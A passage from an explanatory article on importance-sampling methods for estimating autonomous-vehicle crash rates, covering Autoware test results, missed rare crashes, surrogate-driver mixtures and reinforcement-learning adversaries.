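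Autoware crashes so often that this test hardly needed a large speed-up. Ordinary simulated traffic would have produced 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. Liu and colleagues do not report such a run, which would have been a useful check on the weighting. The speed-up matters much more for a car about as safe as a human driver, but the weighting is hard to check this way for such a car.

The test also exposed a fault in a small roundabout, where a vehicle entering slightly too far made Autoware replan its path and then stop permanently. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. Autoware also failed to slow down for aggressive drivers when it had the right of way, which led to several crashes.

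Importance sampling needs no rule for fault to handle crashes that another driver's recklessness makes nearly unavoidable. These crashes still count, but only as often as the traffic model predicts such recklessness. This suits an estimate of the overall crash rate, but engineers deciding which crashes to fix still need a way to tell which ones the car could have avoided.

### Crashes missing from the estimate

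The tested car in the cut-in example could also have a second fault. In one of every million runs without a cut-in, it brakes for a shadow and the car behind hits it. The true crash rate would then be two in a million. A tester who still makes another car cut in on half of 20,000 runs has 10,000 runs in which the shadow crash could occur, and a 99% chance of never seeing it. If the crash never appears, the estimate will be about one in a million, half the true rate, with a reported standard error of only 10%.

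In the remaining 1% of cases, the shadow crash occurs with a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 100 in a million, 50 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many such tests, but a tester usually runs only one. If the adversary cut in on every run, the shadow crash could never occur, and even the average would be wrong.

The weights of all runs, with or without a crash, should average 1, and checking this can reveal that $q$ neglects a common kind of traffic. But if $q$ misses a crash whose probability is one in a million, the expected average falls only from 1 to 0.999999, which is too small a change to detect.

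Yang and colleagues showed this problem in a simulated overtaking manoeuvre. When they used a stand-in that drove more cautiously than the tested car, the estimated crash rate did not converge to the rate from ordinary traffic. The stand-in presumably avoided crashes that the tested car did not, so the adversary rarely created the situations that led to them.

A combination of three stand-ins, with normal, aggressive and cautious driving styles, gave correct crash rate estimates for all three tested cars. The researchers then used dense reinforcement learning to find the mixture that best matched each car. The learning concentrated on states where the stand-ins' crash probabilities differed most from the car's.

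| Tested car | Tests in ordinary traffic | Equal mixture of stand-ins | Adapted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard driver model | 123 million | 4.46 million | 2.78 million |
| Same model, other settings | 70.1 million | 1.94 million | 1.52 million |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 157 million | 5.74 million | 3.67 million |

Finding the mixture took only another 35,000 to 49,000 tests. The overall speed-up was 43- to 46-fold, far below the thousands reported elsewhere, although the scenarios and tested cars differed. Adapting the mixture also helps only if each dangerous state is identified as dangerous by at least one stand-in, which Yang and colleagues state as a condition of their convergence proof.

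*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) corrects its failure predictions as testing proceeds. A neural network first learns to predict which starting states lead to failure, using a stand-in for the tested system. The tester then runs the real system mostly from states that the network predicts are dangerous, and periodically retrains the network on the results. With probability $\varepsilon$, the tester instead draws a starting state from the natural distribution.

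The paper's guarantee of complete coverage of failure states holds only if testing continues indefinitely. If the network overlooks a failure with a natural probability of one in a million and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the tester will need about 10 million tests on average to encounter it.

Some of the sampling must therefore come from natural behaviour, but Liu and colleagues describe this part unclearly. They say $q$ is a weighted average of natural and dangerous behaviour, as in the 2021 method, but their printed formula contains only the dangerous part, multiplied by an $\varepsilon$ of 3,000. This is presumably a misprint, because the probabilities would add up to 3,000 and the adversary would never choose a manoeuvre that the stand-in predicts to be harmless. Their stand-in is a model of human driving, so it is least likely to predict failures that no human driver would have, such as stopping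 permanently in a roundabout.

Using several adversaries can also help. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that a good $q$ often has to cover several separate kinds of failure, and presents a method that learns a family of policies and the share of tests each should control. This counters a single adversary's tendency to settle on one kind of crash. But the policies still have to discover a kind of crash before they can sample it more often.
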